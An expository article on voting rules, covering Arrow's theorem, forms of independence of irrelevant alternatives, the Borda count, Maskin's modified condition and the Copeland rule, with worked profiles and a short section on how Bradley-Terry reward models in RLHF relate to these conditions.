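# The Borda count and soft Copeland scoring: ranking rules that relax independence of irrelevant alternatives, and their use on model outputs

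## Arrow's theorem and the independence condition

Social choice theory studies rules for turning several people's preferences into one group decision. In much of it, each person ranks the same options from best to worse, and a rule combines these rankings into one. Elections pose this problem, and it also arises when engineers rank designs by several criteria or when developers of language models collect people's judgments on which of two answers is better. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no such rule can satisfy a short list of conditions that each look reasonable on their own. The Borda count and the Copeland rule satisfy all of these conditions except the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

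### From many rankings to one

The options that a rule ranks are its alternatives, and the full set of individual rankings that it takes as input is a profile. Consider a profile of 100 voters and three alternatives, a, b and c:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | a | b | c |
| 30 | b | c | a |
| 10 | c | b | a |

The vote share p(x,y) is the fraction of voters who prefer x to y. Here p(a,b) = 0.6 and p(a,c) = 0.6, because 60 voters rank a above both b and c and the other 40 rank it below both. The third share, p(b,c), is 0.9 because only the ten voters in the last row prefer c to b. Majority comparisons therefore produce the ranking a, b, c. This makes a the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other by a majority in head-to-head comparison.

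Holliday and Pacuit (2020) point out in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* that some voting theorists regard the choice as clear whenever a Condorcet winner exists. In this profile, however, a group looking for a broadly acceptable outcome could prefer b, because forty voters put a last and nobody puts b last. But seeing that b is never last requires looking at how voters rank it against c, and IIA bars a rule from using that information when it ranks a against b.

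Majority comparisons do not always produce a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the classic example of three voters whose rankings are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Every alternative loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner and no majority ranking. Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. Researchers have found cycles in some large elections, but according to Holliday and Pacuit there is too little empirical work to say how common they are.

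### The theorem

Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda each studied particular rules. Arrow started from properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have them. In what is now the standard form there are five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible profile. With ties allowed there are 13 ways to rank three alternatives, so three voters alone can produce 2,197 profiles.
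- Ordering: the group ranking is complete (it compares every pair, possibly as a tie) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z).
- Pareto condition: if everyone ranks x above y, the group ranking does too.
- IIA: if every individual ranks x against y in the same way in two profiles, the group ranking of x and y is the same in both.
- No dictator: there is no individual whose strict preferences always become the group's, for every pair and in every profile.

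Arrow's theorem is that, for a finite number of individuals and at least three alternatives, no rule satisfies all five conditions. With only two alternatives, simple majority voting meets every condition. With three or more, majority comparison still meets the Pareto condition, IIA and the ban on dictators, but it fails on profiles like the three-voter cycle.

This proof sketch shows why the conditions conflict. A set of voters is decisive if, for every pair x and y, the group ranks x above y whenever all members of the set do. By the Pareto condition, the set of all voters is decisive. Suppose we split any decisive set with at least two members into two parts, G and H. Members of G rank x, y, z, members of H rank z, x, y, and everyone else ranks y, z, x. This is the cycle again, with blocs in place of single voters. G and H together are decisive and both prefer x to y, so the group ranks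 x above y. The group must therefore rank z below x or above y. If z is below x, G has prevailed on x and z although every other voter disagreed. If z is above y, H has prevailed in the same way on y and z.

IIA then extends this one result to every pair. Suppose G prevailed on x against z. By IIA, it prevails in every profile with the same votes on that pair, however voters rank y. So let the members of G rank x, z, y, and let all other voters put z above both x and y, with x and y in either order. The collective ranking puts x above z because G prevails on that pair, and z above y by the Pareto condition, so it puts x above y by transitivity. The voters outside G could rank x and y either way, so by IIA G decides that pair alone. The same step works for the other pairs, so G is decisive, and it is smaller than the set it came from. Repeating the argument leaves a decisive set of one voter,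 who is a dictator.

### Ways out

A workable rule has to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions. One option is to restrict the profiles the rule must handle. Suppose the alternatives lie along a line, such as left to right in politics, and each voter likes them less as they get further from that voter's favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority comparison always yields a ranking when an odd number of voters have such preferences. This option works only where there is good reason to expect them.

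Relaxing the demand for a full ranking offers only a limited way around Arrow's theorem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard considered rules for which strict group preference must be transitive but ties need not be. Those that meet Arrow's other conditions are oligarchies, in which each member of some fixed set of voters holds a veto. Another approach is to collect more than a ranking by having voters grade every alternative on a shared scale, say from excellent to terrible. With an odd number of voters, ordering the alternatives by median grade then satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a closely related impossibility returns if voters may apply very different thresholds for the same grade.

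The remaining option is to keep rankings as the input, accept every profile and relax IIA. The Borda count, which awards points for each place on a ballot, and the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins, both do this. Each scores every alternative and sorts by score, so the output is always complete and transitive. Both also respect unanimity and have no dictator. However, the group's ranking of x and y can change when voters move a third alternative.

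How serious this loss is depends on how strong the case for IIA was. Arrow argued that one can observe preferences among available alternatives but not among unavailable ones. That argument does not cover a third candidate who is running. The political theorist Gerry Mackie has objected that Ralph Nader was a relevant alternative in the ordinary sense in the 2000 United States presidential election, yet IIA excludes preferences about him from the comparison of George W. Bush with Al Gore.

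Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a harsher example, which they credit to Pearce. Four of five children prefer x to y because x gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth dies under x but would be cured under y. The votes on x and y alone favour x by four to one. Only the children's preferences over other conceivable outcomes show how little is at stake for the four and how much for the fifth. The example is persuasive against IIA, but it offers less support for the Borda count or the Copeland rule, because Peitler and Schlag's own remedy uses measured utilities and a ranking gives at most a rough hint of how strong preferences are. The economist Eric Maskin also considers IIA too strong, and Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that modifying the condition removes the impossibility. The political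 scientist Iain McLean, however, has defended IIA, arguing that rules without it are grossly open to manipulation.

Holliday and Pacuit reject IIA for a different reason. In the three-voter cycle, suppose the voter who ranks b, c, a switches to b, a, c. Now a beats both rivals, and it seems right to rank a above b. The votes on a and b were the same in the original cycle, but there any rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike has to return a three-way tie. So the same votes on a pair can justify ranking one alternative above the other in one profile but not in another. This argument supports only a limited departure from IIA, in which the group can withdraw a ranking of two alternatives but not reverse it. The Borda count and the Copeland rule go further. Baigent proved in 1987 that any rule that always returns a full ranking of four or more alternatives, respects unanimity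 and treats voters alike must sometimes switch from ranking x above y to ranking y above x, even though every vote on that pair stays the same.

### Three conditions with one name

Arrow's IIA considers two profiles with the same alternatives that differ in how people rank the alternatives outside the pair being compared. Two other conditions are also called IIA.

The deletion version of independence requires that if an alternative is removed and voters' rankings of the rest stay the same, any remaining winner must still win. Florida's 2000 presidential election probably violated this condition. Bush won with Nader on the ballot, but most Nader voters probably preferred Gore to Bush, in which case Gore would have won a two-way race. Arrow did not clearly separate the deletion condition from his own. To motivate IIA, he imagined a candidate who dies after polling, and argued that the choice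 among the survivors should not depend on preferences about the dead candidate. In that example, the list of available candidates changes but the voters' rankings do not. Bengt Hansson concluded in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another, though Bordes and Tideman later disputed this. Peitler and Schlag trace the difficulty to an unstated assumption of menu independence, under which the group has one ranking and applies it to whatever alternatives are available. They argue that the pairwise form of IIA follows only under that assumption.

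The two conditions are logically distinct, and Holliday and Pacuit construct a rule that satisfies the deletion version and violates Arrow's. Striking a candidate from a finished Borda ranking leaves the others in the same order, but erasing the candidate from every ballot and scoring again can change which of the others wins. Under this second procedure, no rule that follows the majority between two alternatives can satisfy the deletion version. In the three-voter cycle, if a is among the winners, removing b makes a lose to c by two votes to one. The same argument rules out b and c as winners.

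The third condition concerns probabilities. The psychologist Duncan Luce considered a chooser who does not always pick the same option from the same set. His choice axiom, which he put forward in the late 1950s, is equivalent to the requirement that the odds of choosing x over y do not depend on which other options are present. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, restate Luce's main result. Provided that every option has some chance of winning any pairwise choice, the axiom holds exactly when each option x has a score r(x) and the chance of choosing x from a set is exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r(y)) over all options y in the set. For a set of two this is the Bradley-Terry model:

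p(x,y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Luce described his axiom as a probabilistic form of Arrow's principle, but Paramesh Ray, comparing the various IIA conditions in 1973, placed it in "a different category altogether". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved a formal link between Luce's axiom and a consistency condition on a single chooser whose set of options grows or shrinks. That condition is related to the deletion version of IIA, but it does not apply to how a group should combine several people's rankings.

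### Why Luce's axiom does not give Arrow's condition

The distinction has practical consequences because developers use the Bradley-Terry model to train reward models. A reward model gives each of a language model's answers a single score, and developers fit these scores to people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then use the scores to train the language model, which shifts probability toward higher-scoring answers (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026).

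Given its scores, such a model satisfies Luce's axiom by construction, but Arrow's condition applies to how the scores are derived from people's judgments. In the 100-voter profile, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for a over b and 9 to 1 for b over c. Odds multiply in a Bradley-Terry model, so scores that matched both figures would imply odds of 13.5 to 1 for a over c, or a vote share of about 0.93. The actual share is 0.6, so no set of scores reproduces all three vote shares. Any fit is a compromise among them, which makes the gap between a and b depend on the votes on c.

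The effect is large enough to reverse the order of a and b. When each pair is compared equally often, a direct calculation of the maximum-likelihood scores puts b above a, with a fitted probability of 0.46 that a voter prefers a to b. If the 30 voters who ranked b, c, a switch to b, a, c, p(a,b) is still 0.6 because no voter has changed their ranking of a and b, but the maximum-likelihood scores now put a above b, with a fitted probability of 0.58. Each fitted model satisfies Luce's axiom exactly, but the change in order from one to the other violates Arrow's condition. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) connects this behaviour to the Borda count.

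*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF, with human raters as the voters, and concludes that any rule satisfying the Pareto condition, transitivity and IIA must give all authority to one rater. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the pooled judgments violates IIA, so the theorem does not make it dictatorial. The deletion version of IIA, which requires that removing an option leave the ranking of the others unchanged, can fail as well. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model trained by RLHF on preferences between two options, R and B, almost always chose B, the majority's favourite. When the data also included a third option, G, the model almost always chose R. The preference data were synthetic and the scenario was chosen to test for this failure, so the experiment shows that the reversal can happen, but not how often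 it would happen with real raters.

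## The Borda count and the weaker independence it satisfies

A positional scoring rule gives an alternative a fixed number of points for its place on each ballot and ranks the alternatives by total points. Plurality voting is the simplest such rule, with one point for first place and none for any other. The Borda count gives an alternative one point for every alternative the voter ranks below it, so with three alternatives the places earn 2, 1 and 0 points. Awarding 3, 2 and 1 points instead would not change the ranking, because only the equal steps between places matter and every total would rise by the same amount.

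The German churchman and philosopher Nicholas of Cusa described this method in the 1430s and argued unsuccessfully for using it to elect the Holy Roman Emperor. The French mathematician and naval engineer Jean-Charles de Borda devised it again in 1770. The French Academy of Sciences, to which Borda belonged, adopted it in the 1790s to elect new members.

### Points as pairwise votes

A Borda score is also a tally of head-to-head votes. On one ballot, x earns a point for each alternative y that the voter ranks below it. Summing over ballots therefore counts every case in which some voter prefers x to some y. The same cases can also be grouped by rival: with n voters, n × p(x,y) of them prefer x to y. This gives

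B(x) = n × (the sum of p(x,y) over every other alternative y)

Both ways of counting give the same scores for the 100-voter profile:

| Alternative | Points by place | Points by pairwise votes | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60 × 2 | 60 over b, 60 over c | 120 |
| b | 30 × 2 + 70 × 1 | 40 over a, 90 over c | 130 |
| c | 10 × 2 + 30 × 1 | 40 over a, 10 over b | 50 |

So b wins, although 60 of the 100 voters put a first. In the direct comparison a gets 20 more votes than b, but b gets 30 more votes against c than a does. The Borda count adds each candidate's votes from both of its comparisons, so b finishes 10 ahead.

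The result depends on how much a second place is worth. If first place earned one point and second place a fraction s of a point, a would score 60 and b would score 30 + 70s, so b would win whenever s was above 3/7, or about 0.43. Plurality voting sets s at 0 and the Borda count sets it at 0.5, so anyone arguing for b has to justify the equal steps between places.

### Arrow's conditions, one at a time

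The Borda count is defined for every profile, because any set of complete rankings yields point totals, and sorting by those totals meets the ordering condition. It also satisfies the Pareto condition. A voter who ranks x above y gives x at least one more point than y, so if all n voters do this, x finishes at least n points ahead. The Borda count also has no dictator. Exchanging two voters' ballots leaves the totals unchanged, so if one voter's preferences always prevailed, every other voter's would too, which is impossible when they disagree.

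The Borda count violates IIA. Suppose the 60 voters who rank a, b, c move c up one place, to a, c, b. No voter has changed their preference between a and b, which is still 60 to 40 in favor of a. But b loses the 60 points it earned by ranking above c on those ballots, and the scores become a 120, c 110 and b 70. The group now ranks a above b, reversing their earlier order.

The deletion version of independence fails in the same profile. If c withdraws from the original election and the ballots are scored again, a beats b by 60 points to 40.

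### Maskin's modified condition

Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, objects that IIA prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one alternative to another, and proposes a weaker condition, modified IIA. Modified IIA requires the group ranking of two alternatives, x and y, to be the same in two profiles if each voter ranks x against y the same way in both and places the same number of alternatives between them in both.

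The Borda count satisfies modified IIA because a voter who ranks x above y with k alternatives between them gives x k + 1 more points than y, so the difference between two Borda scores depends only on these gaps. In the original profile, 60 voters place a one step above b, which is worth 60 points to a. Another 30 place b two steps above a and ten place b one step above a, which is worth 70 points to b. When the 60 voters move c between a and b, their gap doubles and a leads by 120 to 70. Modified IIA permits this reversal because the gaps have changed.

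Modified IIA still excludes some familiar rules. Maskin gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, in which 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality voting, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% group switches to Kasich, Trump, Rubio, Kasich wins with 60% of first places. That group ranks Kasich one step above Trump both before and after the switch, so modified IIA requires the same ranking of the two in both cases. Plurality voting violates this, and a similar example rules out runoff systems. Under the Borda count, Kasich leads Trump by 20 points per 100 voters in both cases.

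Maskin concludes that modified IIA is strong enough to rule out spoilers, but his definition of a spoiler is narrow. He treats a candidate who does not run as one whom everyone ranks last, and a spoiler as one who changes the result between two others by rising to first place on some ballots. Under the Borda count, a candidate who rises only to the middle can also change that result. If all 100 voters put c last, with 60 preferring a to b and 40 preferring b to a, then a beats b by 160 to 140. If c moves to the top on ten of the 40 ballots that rank b over a, a still leads b by 20 points. If c also moves between b and a on the other 30, we get the original profile, in which b wins by ten points.

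### What the theorem assumes

Maskin's theorem is that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that accepts every profile and satisfies modified IIA together with four further conditions:

- Anonymity: exchanging ballots between voters does not change the result.
- Neutrality: relabelling the alternatives relabels the result in the same way.
- Positive responsiveness: if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x does not fall relative to y in the group ranking, and a tie between them turns into a lead for x.
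- Ranking consistency: if separate groups of voters each produce the same ranking without ties, its top alternative is also first when the groups vote together.

Continuity means that if x ranks at least as high as y in every profile of a series, it also does so in the profile that the series approaches. The theorem assumes that no voter is indifferent between two alternatives and that there is a continuum of voters, so that a group can make up any fraction of the electorate. The proof appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in February 2025. According to Maskin, nearly every rule in use meets all the conditions except modified IIA, so that condition would be what distinguishes the Borda count.

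A special case shows why the steps are equal. Let a third of the voters rank x, y, z, a third y, z, x, and a third z, x, y. This is Condorcet's cycle again, so anonymity and neutrality force a tie. On the ballots x, y, z and z, x, y, x stands one step above y, so by modified IIA voters can switch between these two ballots without breaking the tie between x and y. So x and y tie whenever two-thirds of the voters place x one step above y and the remaining third rank y, z, x, which places y two steps above x. By positive responsiveness, x moves ahead as soon as the first group exceeds two-thirds. Two voters with a gap of one step thus balance one voter with a gap of two, as in the Borda count. None of the conditions involves comparing the strength of different voters' preferences, but together they determine such a comparison. For other profiles, the proof breaks a Borda tie into symmetric pieces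 like this one and uses ranking consistency and continuity to recombine them.

Real electorates are finite, and Maskin left open whether the result holds for them. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, show that it does if continuity is replaced by a similar axiom, which requires that the outcome not be too sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences. Without such additions, the answer depends on the number of alternatives. For three alternatives, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and the Pareto condition but are far from the Borda count. These rules exist for infinite electorates and for large enough finite ones. For four or more alternatives and any finite number of voters, Gendler (2024), in *Good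 election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, a preprint revised in November 2025, proves without assuming continuity or ranking consistency that the Borda count is the only rule that accepts every profile and satisfies modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition.

### Young's and Saari's conditions

In 1974 the mathematician and economist H. Peyton Young proved an older characterisation that does not use independence. Among rules that pick a winner, or several in a tie, from any finite set of ballots, the Borda count is the only one with four properties. It is neutral between alternatives. It is faithful, meaning that a single voter gets their first choice. It is consistent, meaning that if two separate groups have winners in common, those are the winners when the groups vote together. It also satisfies cancellation, meaning that if every pair of alternatives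 splits the voters evenly, all the alternatives tie.

Maskin calls consistency a very strong condition because Young showed in 1975 that, combined with equal treatment of voters and of alternatives, it leaves only scoring rules. Maskin's own condition, ranking consistency, is much weaker because it applies only when the groups agree on an entire ranking. In Young's theorem, adding cancellation leaves only the Borda count. For example, if there are two ballots, a, b, c and c, b, a, every pair splits one to one, so cancellation requires all three alternatives to tie. If first place scores 1, second place s and last place 0, then a and c score 1 each and b scores 2s, so s must be one half.

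In the 1990s, the mathematician Donald Saari proposed a condition close to Maskin's. His "intensity of binary independence" lets the group ranking of two alternatives depend on how each voter orders them and on how many others the voter puts between them. Like Maskin's condition, it requires a scoring rule to have equal steps between ranks. On the ballots a, b, c and b, a, c, any scoring rule ties a and b. Changing the second ballot to c, b, a still leaves b immediately above a, so a and b must stay tied, which again requires s to be one half.

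### Do gaps on a ballot measure strength of preference?

These theorems give a reason to use the Borda count only if the number of alternatives a voter ranks between x and y is relevant to how the group should rank them. Maskin argues that it is, because the number is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Suppose an observer knows a voter's ranking of x, y and z but not how much the voter values each, and has no prior information that distinguishes the three. Take any three values, high, middle and low. If z lies between x and y, the difference in value between x and y is high minus low. If z lies below both, the difference is high minus middle, and if z lies above both, it is middle minus low. These last two cases are equally likely because all orders are equally likely beforehand, and their differences add up to high minus low. With three alternatives, the expected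 difference is therefore exactly twice as large when z lies between x and y as when it does not.

One could instead ask voters directly how strongly they feel. Maskin replies that no experiment can verify their answers, whereas we can check which of x and y someone prefers by offering them the choice. Voters also have a reason to exaggerate, even when there are only two alternatives. Inferring strength from rankings avoids the direct question but relies on the observer's ignorance. Maskin defends this assumption for a rule that a society adopts long before it knows which alternatives will arise. In a particular election, people often know that two candidates are similar or that someone added a third for a purpose, and the inference is then no longer justified.

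A broader defence of the Borda count is that it uses more information than other rules. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) argues that plurality voting discards everything below first place, and that pairwise votes discard much of the distribution of rankings. The point about plurality is sound, but the comparison with pairwise votes is weaker. Borda scores are sums of pairwise votes, so two profiles with the same pairwise vote shares always get the same Borda ranking. The Borda count does use the size of each majority, which a rule based only on who won each pair ignores.

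Condorcet objected in the eighteenth century that Borda's method was bound to lead to error because it relied on irrelevant factors. The economist Klaus Nehring makes a modern version of this objection in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (2018). In his example, a majority prefers project b to project a, and someone then adds several slightly worse variants of a. Everyone prefers a to each variant, and the voters who prefer a to b also prefer every variant to b. Suppose ten of 100 voters prefer a to b, and the other 90 rank b first, then a, then the variants. With nine variants, each of the ten voters gives a ten more points than b, while each of the 90 gives b one more point than a. So a gains 100 points on b, loses 90, and wins, although no voter's preference between a and b has changed. Enough such variants can overturn any majority short of unanimity.

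Nehring considers two readings of this example. If the variants are plainly versions of a with a few pennies thrown away, anyone could have predicted how voters would rank them, so the extra rankings add no information. If the alternatives are only labels, some voters' preference for all the variants over b may be slight evidence for a. Even then, the Borda count puts no limit on the total weight of such evidence.

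This objection targets the weak point in Maskin's argument, which is that his observer treats the alternatives as interchangeable. A list with nine copies of one project is not a random sample of what voters might care about. The 100-voter profile has a milder form of the same problem. Every voter ranks b and c next to each other, which makes them clones, and 90 of the 100 prefer b. The 30 voters who rank b, c, a give b two points more than a, while the ten who rank c, b, a give it only one more. The ballots alone cannot show whether c is a slightly worse version of b or a distinct alternative that happens to share b's supporters. In the first case, the larger gap reflects the makeup of the list more than how strongly those 30 voters feel. In the second, it could reflect a real difference in strength.

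Even so, Nehring finds that the Borda count has a virtue no other scoring rule shares. Suppose a majority prefers x to y, and x also wins more votes than y against every third alternative. Both the direct and the indirect comparisons favour x, so choosing y looks hard to justify. The Borda count never chooses y in such a case, because x's score must be higher, but every other scoring rule does in some profile. Nehring therefore keeps the averaging over comparisons and changes the weights.

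### Weighting the comparisons

The Borda count gives every comparison the same weight, while Nehring's Pluri-Borda rule weights each comparison alternative y by w(y), the share of voters who rank it first. The score of x is the sum of w(y) × p(x,y) over all alternatives y, where p(x,y) is the share of voters who prefer x to y and p(x,x) is set at 0.5. This is the probability that one randomly chosen voter prefers x to another's favourite, counting cases where that favourite is x as half.

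In the 100-voter profile, the weights are 0.6 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.1 for c. The scores are 0.54 for a, 0.48 for b and 0.32 for c, so a wins. Most of b's advantage under the Borda count came from its 90 votes against c, which now carries little weight because only ten voters put it first. An alternative that everyone ranks below some other has no first places and therefore no weight, so Nehring's inferior variants cannot change the choice between a and b. Nehring shows that no other weights satisfy two conditions: they ignore such alternatives, and when two groups of voters merge, the combined weights are the average of the groups' weights in proportion to group size.

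Under Pluri-Borda, moving an alternative up on some ballots can make it lose. Suppose 51 voters rank a, b, c; 29 rank b, c, a; and 20 rank c, b, a. The Pluri-Borda scores are about 0.50 for a and 0.55 for b, so b wins although a majority puts a first. If the 20 voters then move b above c, c has no first places left and therefore no weight. The choice reduces to the majority vote between a and b, and a wins by 0.505 to 0.495. This cannot happen under the Borda count, because moving an alternative up only adds to its score.

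Nehring accepts such reversals. He argues that the expectation that rising on a ballot should never hurt assumes everything else stays fixed, and here the weights change for good reason. He does not claim that the weights are ideal, and he sets strategic voting aside. His proposal protects the Borda count from inferior variants, but it gives up a property that many people would expect from any voting rule.

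### The Condorcet winner under the Borda count

In the original profile the Condorcet winner, a, comes second, and it could not have come last. With m alternatives and n voters, each ballot gives m(m − 1)/2 points in total, so the average Borda score is n(m − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes against each of its m − 1 rivals, so its score is always above the average. In this profile the average is 100 and a scores 120. By the same reasoning, an alternative that loses to every other by a majority scores below the average and can never win.

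The Borda count gives no such guarantee of first place, even to an alternative that a majority ranks first. In the worst case, a single rival comes second on all of that majority's ballots and first on all the others, where the majority's favourite comes last. The favourite is therefore guaranteed to win only if its share of first places is above (m − 1)/m. This threshold is two-thirds with three alternatives, which is why 60 first places out of 100 were not enough for a, and 90% with ten.

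In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a version of the Borda count for awarding a fellowship at Christ Church, Oxford. The fellows used it, noticed that a candidate who beat every other candidate head to head had not won, and gave that candidate the fellowship instead.

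## The Copeland rule and what it discards

The fellows who set aside their own Borda result wanted to elect the candidate who had beaten every other. The Copeland rule builds that principle into the score. It compares every pair of alternatives by majority vote, and an alternative's Copeland score is the number of others it beats. If a pair ties, each side usually gets half a point.

The Borda count adds up an alternative's vote shares against its rivals. The Copeland score first replaces each share with 1 if it is above 0.5, with 0 if it is below, and with ½ if it is exactly 0.5. In the 100-voter profile this changes the winner:

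| Alternative | Vote shares | Borda score per voter | Majority results | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 + 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| b | 0.4 + 0.9 | 1.3 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.4 + 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The Copeland rule is like ranking teams by matches won, while the Borda count is like ranking them by total goals. Under the Copeland rule, b gets one point for its 90% share against c, the same as it would get for a 51% share.

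Ignoring the size of majorities makes the Copeland winner harder to change by adding alternatives. In Nehring's example, where adding slightly worse variants of a makes a the Borda winner, the Copeland rule still elects b however many variants there are, because b beats a and each variant by 90 to 10. But the rule discards information that many people would want to use. Suppose 51 voters rank a, b, c and 49 rank b, c, a. The Copeland scores are again 2, 1 and 0, the same as if all 100 voters had ranked a, b, c, although nearly half the voters put a last and everyone puts b first or second. The Borda count favours b by 149 points to 102.

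### Llull's election procedure

The rule is named after the mathematician Arthur Copeland, who presented it in a 1951 seminar at the University of Michigan. The Catalan mystic and missionary Ramon Llull had described a version of it almost seven centuries earlier, as a way to choose church leaders. The full procedure is in his tract *Artifitium electionis personarum*, probably written between 1274 and 1283, which Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) published with a translation in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*. Electowiki's *Copeland's method* dates Llull's version to 1299, but the tract he wrote that year does not use every pairwise comparison, as McLean, Lorrey and Colomer point out in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*.

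Llull's example has 16 people who are both voters and candidates, which makes 120 pairs. For each pair, the two candidates leave the hall and the others say under oath which is worthier. Whoever gets more votes receives a dot beside their name, and the candidate with the most dots wins. If several candidates tie, the others vote again between them, and lots settle any remaining tie.

Nicholas of Cusa knew Llull's 1299 tract, whose only surviving copy is probably in Nicholas's handwriting, but he argued for the Borda count instead. McLean and colleagues believe that he rejected Llull's approach deliberately. They also note that the two men had different elections in mind. Llull treated votes as imperfect judgments of God's will, while Nicholas expected the electors of an emperor to pursue the interests of their own territories.

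When a pair tied, Llull gave both candidates a full dot. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Constructive Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) defines a family of Copeland rules in which a tie can be worth anything from zero to one point. Half a point is the most common choice, though some authors use zero. The group stage of the football World Cup in effect uses a third, since a win earns three points and a draw one. Another common version subtracts defeats from victories, which gives the same ranking as half a point per tie.

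These choices matter only when some pair ties exactly, but then they can decide the winner. Suppose x beats z and w but loses to y, z beats w, and y ties with both z and w. Then x scores 2, and y scores 1 plus twice the value of a tie. If a tie is worth half a point, x and y have equal scores. If it is worth less, x wins, and if it is worth more, y wins.

### Condorcet winners and Arrow's conditions

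With m alternatives, a Condorcet winner beats all m − 1 others and scores m − 1. Every other alternative has lost at least one comparison, so it can score at most m − 2. The Copeland rule therefore elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, regardless of how ties are scored. An alternative that loses to all the others scores zero and never wins, because each of the others scores at least 1.

The rule also satisfies the Pareto condition. If everyone ranks x above y, then x beats y. Anyone who prefers y to some third alternative z must also prefer x to z, so x does at least as well as y against every z and finishes at least one point ahead. No voter is a dictator, because exchanging two voters' ballots leaves every majority unchanged. Moving a winning alternative up on some ballots cannot make it lose, because its score cannot fall and its rivals' scores cannot rise.

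The Copeland rule violates IIA. Consider a second profile of 100 voters, with four alternatives:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | D | B | C | A |
| 30 | A | B | C | D |
| 30 | C | A | D | B |

Here A beats B and D, C beats A and D, B beats only C, and D beats only B. A and C score 2 each, and B and D score 1 each, so the group ranks A above B. If every voter now moves D to the bottom, B beats D and gains a point, while A and C keep their two. A, B and C now tie, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

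Moving D differently reverses the order of A and B. Suppose the first group ranks B, C, D, A, the second keeps its ranking, and the third ranks C, D, A, B. Now D loses to B but beats A, so B scores 2 and A scores 1, even though 60 of the 100 voters still prefer A to B.

The Copeland rule also violates Maskin's modified IIA. It ties all the alternatives in Condorcet's three-way cycle. If the voters who rank c, a, b switch to a, b, c, they still rank a one step above b, so modified IIA requires a and b to stay tied. But a now beats both rivals, so the Copeland rule ranks it above b.

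### Independence outside the Smith set

The rule does satisfy a weaker kind of independence, which depends on the Smith set, the smallest set of alternatives whose members each beat every alternative outside it. The set contains only the Condorcet winner when there is one, and all three alternatives in a three-way cycle.

A Copeland winner always belongs to the Smith set. If k of the m alternatives are in the set, each of them beats the m − k alternatives outside it and so scores at least m − k. An outsider can earn points only against other outsiders, so it scores at most m − k − 1. Removing an outsider takes exactly one point from every member of the set, so the winner does not change. Voters can also move an outsider on their ballots without affecting the winner, as long as every member of the set still beats it.

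Unlike the Copeland rule, the Borda count lacks this form of independence. In the original profile, a is the only member of the Smith set, but removing c changes the Borda winner from b to a. The Borda count does satisfy modified IIA, which the Copeland rule violates.

This protection covers only the winner, so the order of the alternatives outside the set can still change. It also does not cover weak alternatives inside the set. In the four-alternative profile, D belongs to the Smith set because it beats B, which beats C, which beats A. Yet A beats both D and B, and B is the only alternative that D beats. Electowiki credits this profile to Forest Simmons and uses it to show that removing an alternative as clearly inferior as D can change the set of winners.

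Adding a clone can change the outcome in the same way. With D gone, A, B and C tie at one point each. Suppose a slightly worse version of C is added, which every voter ranks just below C. B and C both beat this clone and rise to two points, but A loses to it and drops out of the tie. Adding clones of losing alternatives cannot defeat a Condorcet winner, such as b in Nehring's example, but it can affect the outcome when the leading alternatives form a cycle. *The Copeland method* (Saari and Merlin, 1996) uses geometry to characterise all the ways Copeland rankings can change as candidates enter or leave, and all the ways they can relate to the rankings of positional scoring rules.

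### Frequent ties

With so few possible scores, ties are common. If no pair ties, three alternatives can score only 2, 1 and 0, or 1 each in a cycle. Four alternatives share six points, and without a Condorcet winner none has more than two. If only one had two points, the others would have at most one each, for a total of five, so at least two must tie for first place. The same argument applies within the Smith set, so without tied pairs the rule can pick a single winner from a cycle only if the cycle involves at least five alternatives.

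Colomer (2013), in *Ramon Llull*, describes Llull's exhaustive comparisons as more effective than Condorcet's principle at producing a winner. This advantage is limited with few candidates. With three or four and no tied pairs, the rule picks a single winner only when a Condorcet winner exists. Simulations by Richard Darlington suggest that even with up to ten candidates, it picks a single winner in fewer than half of the elections without a Condorcet winner.

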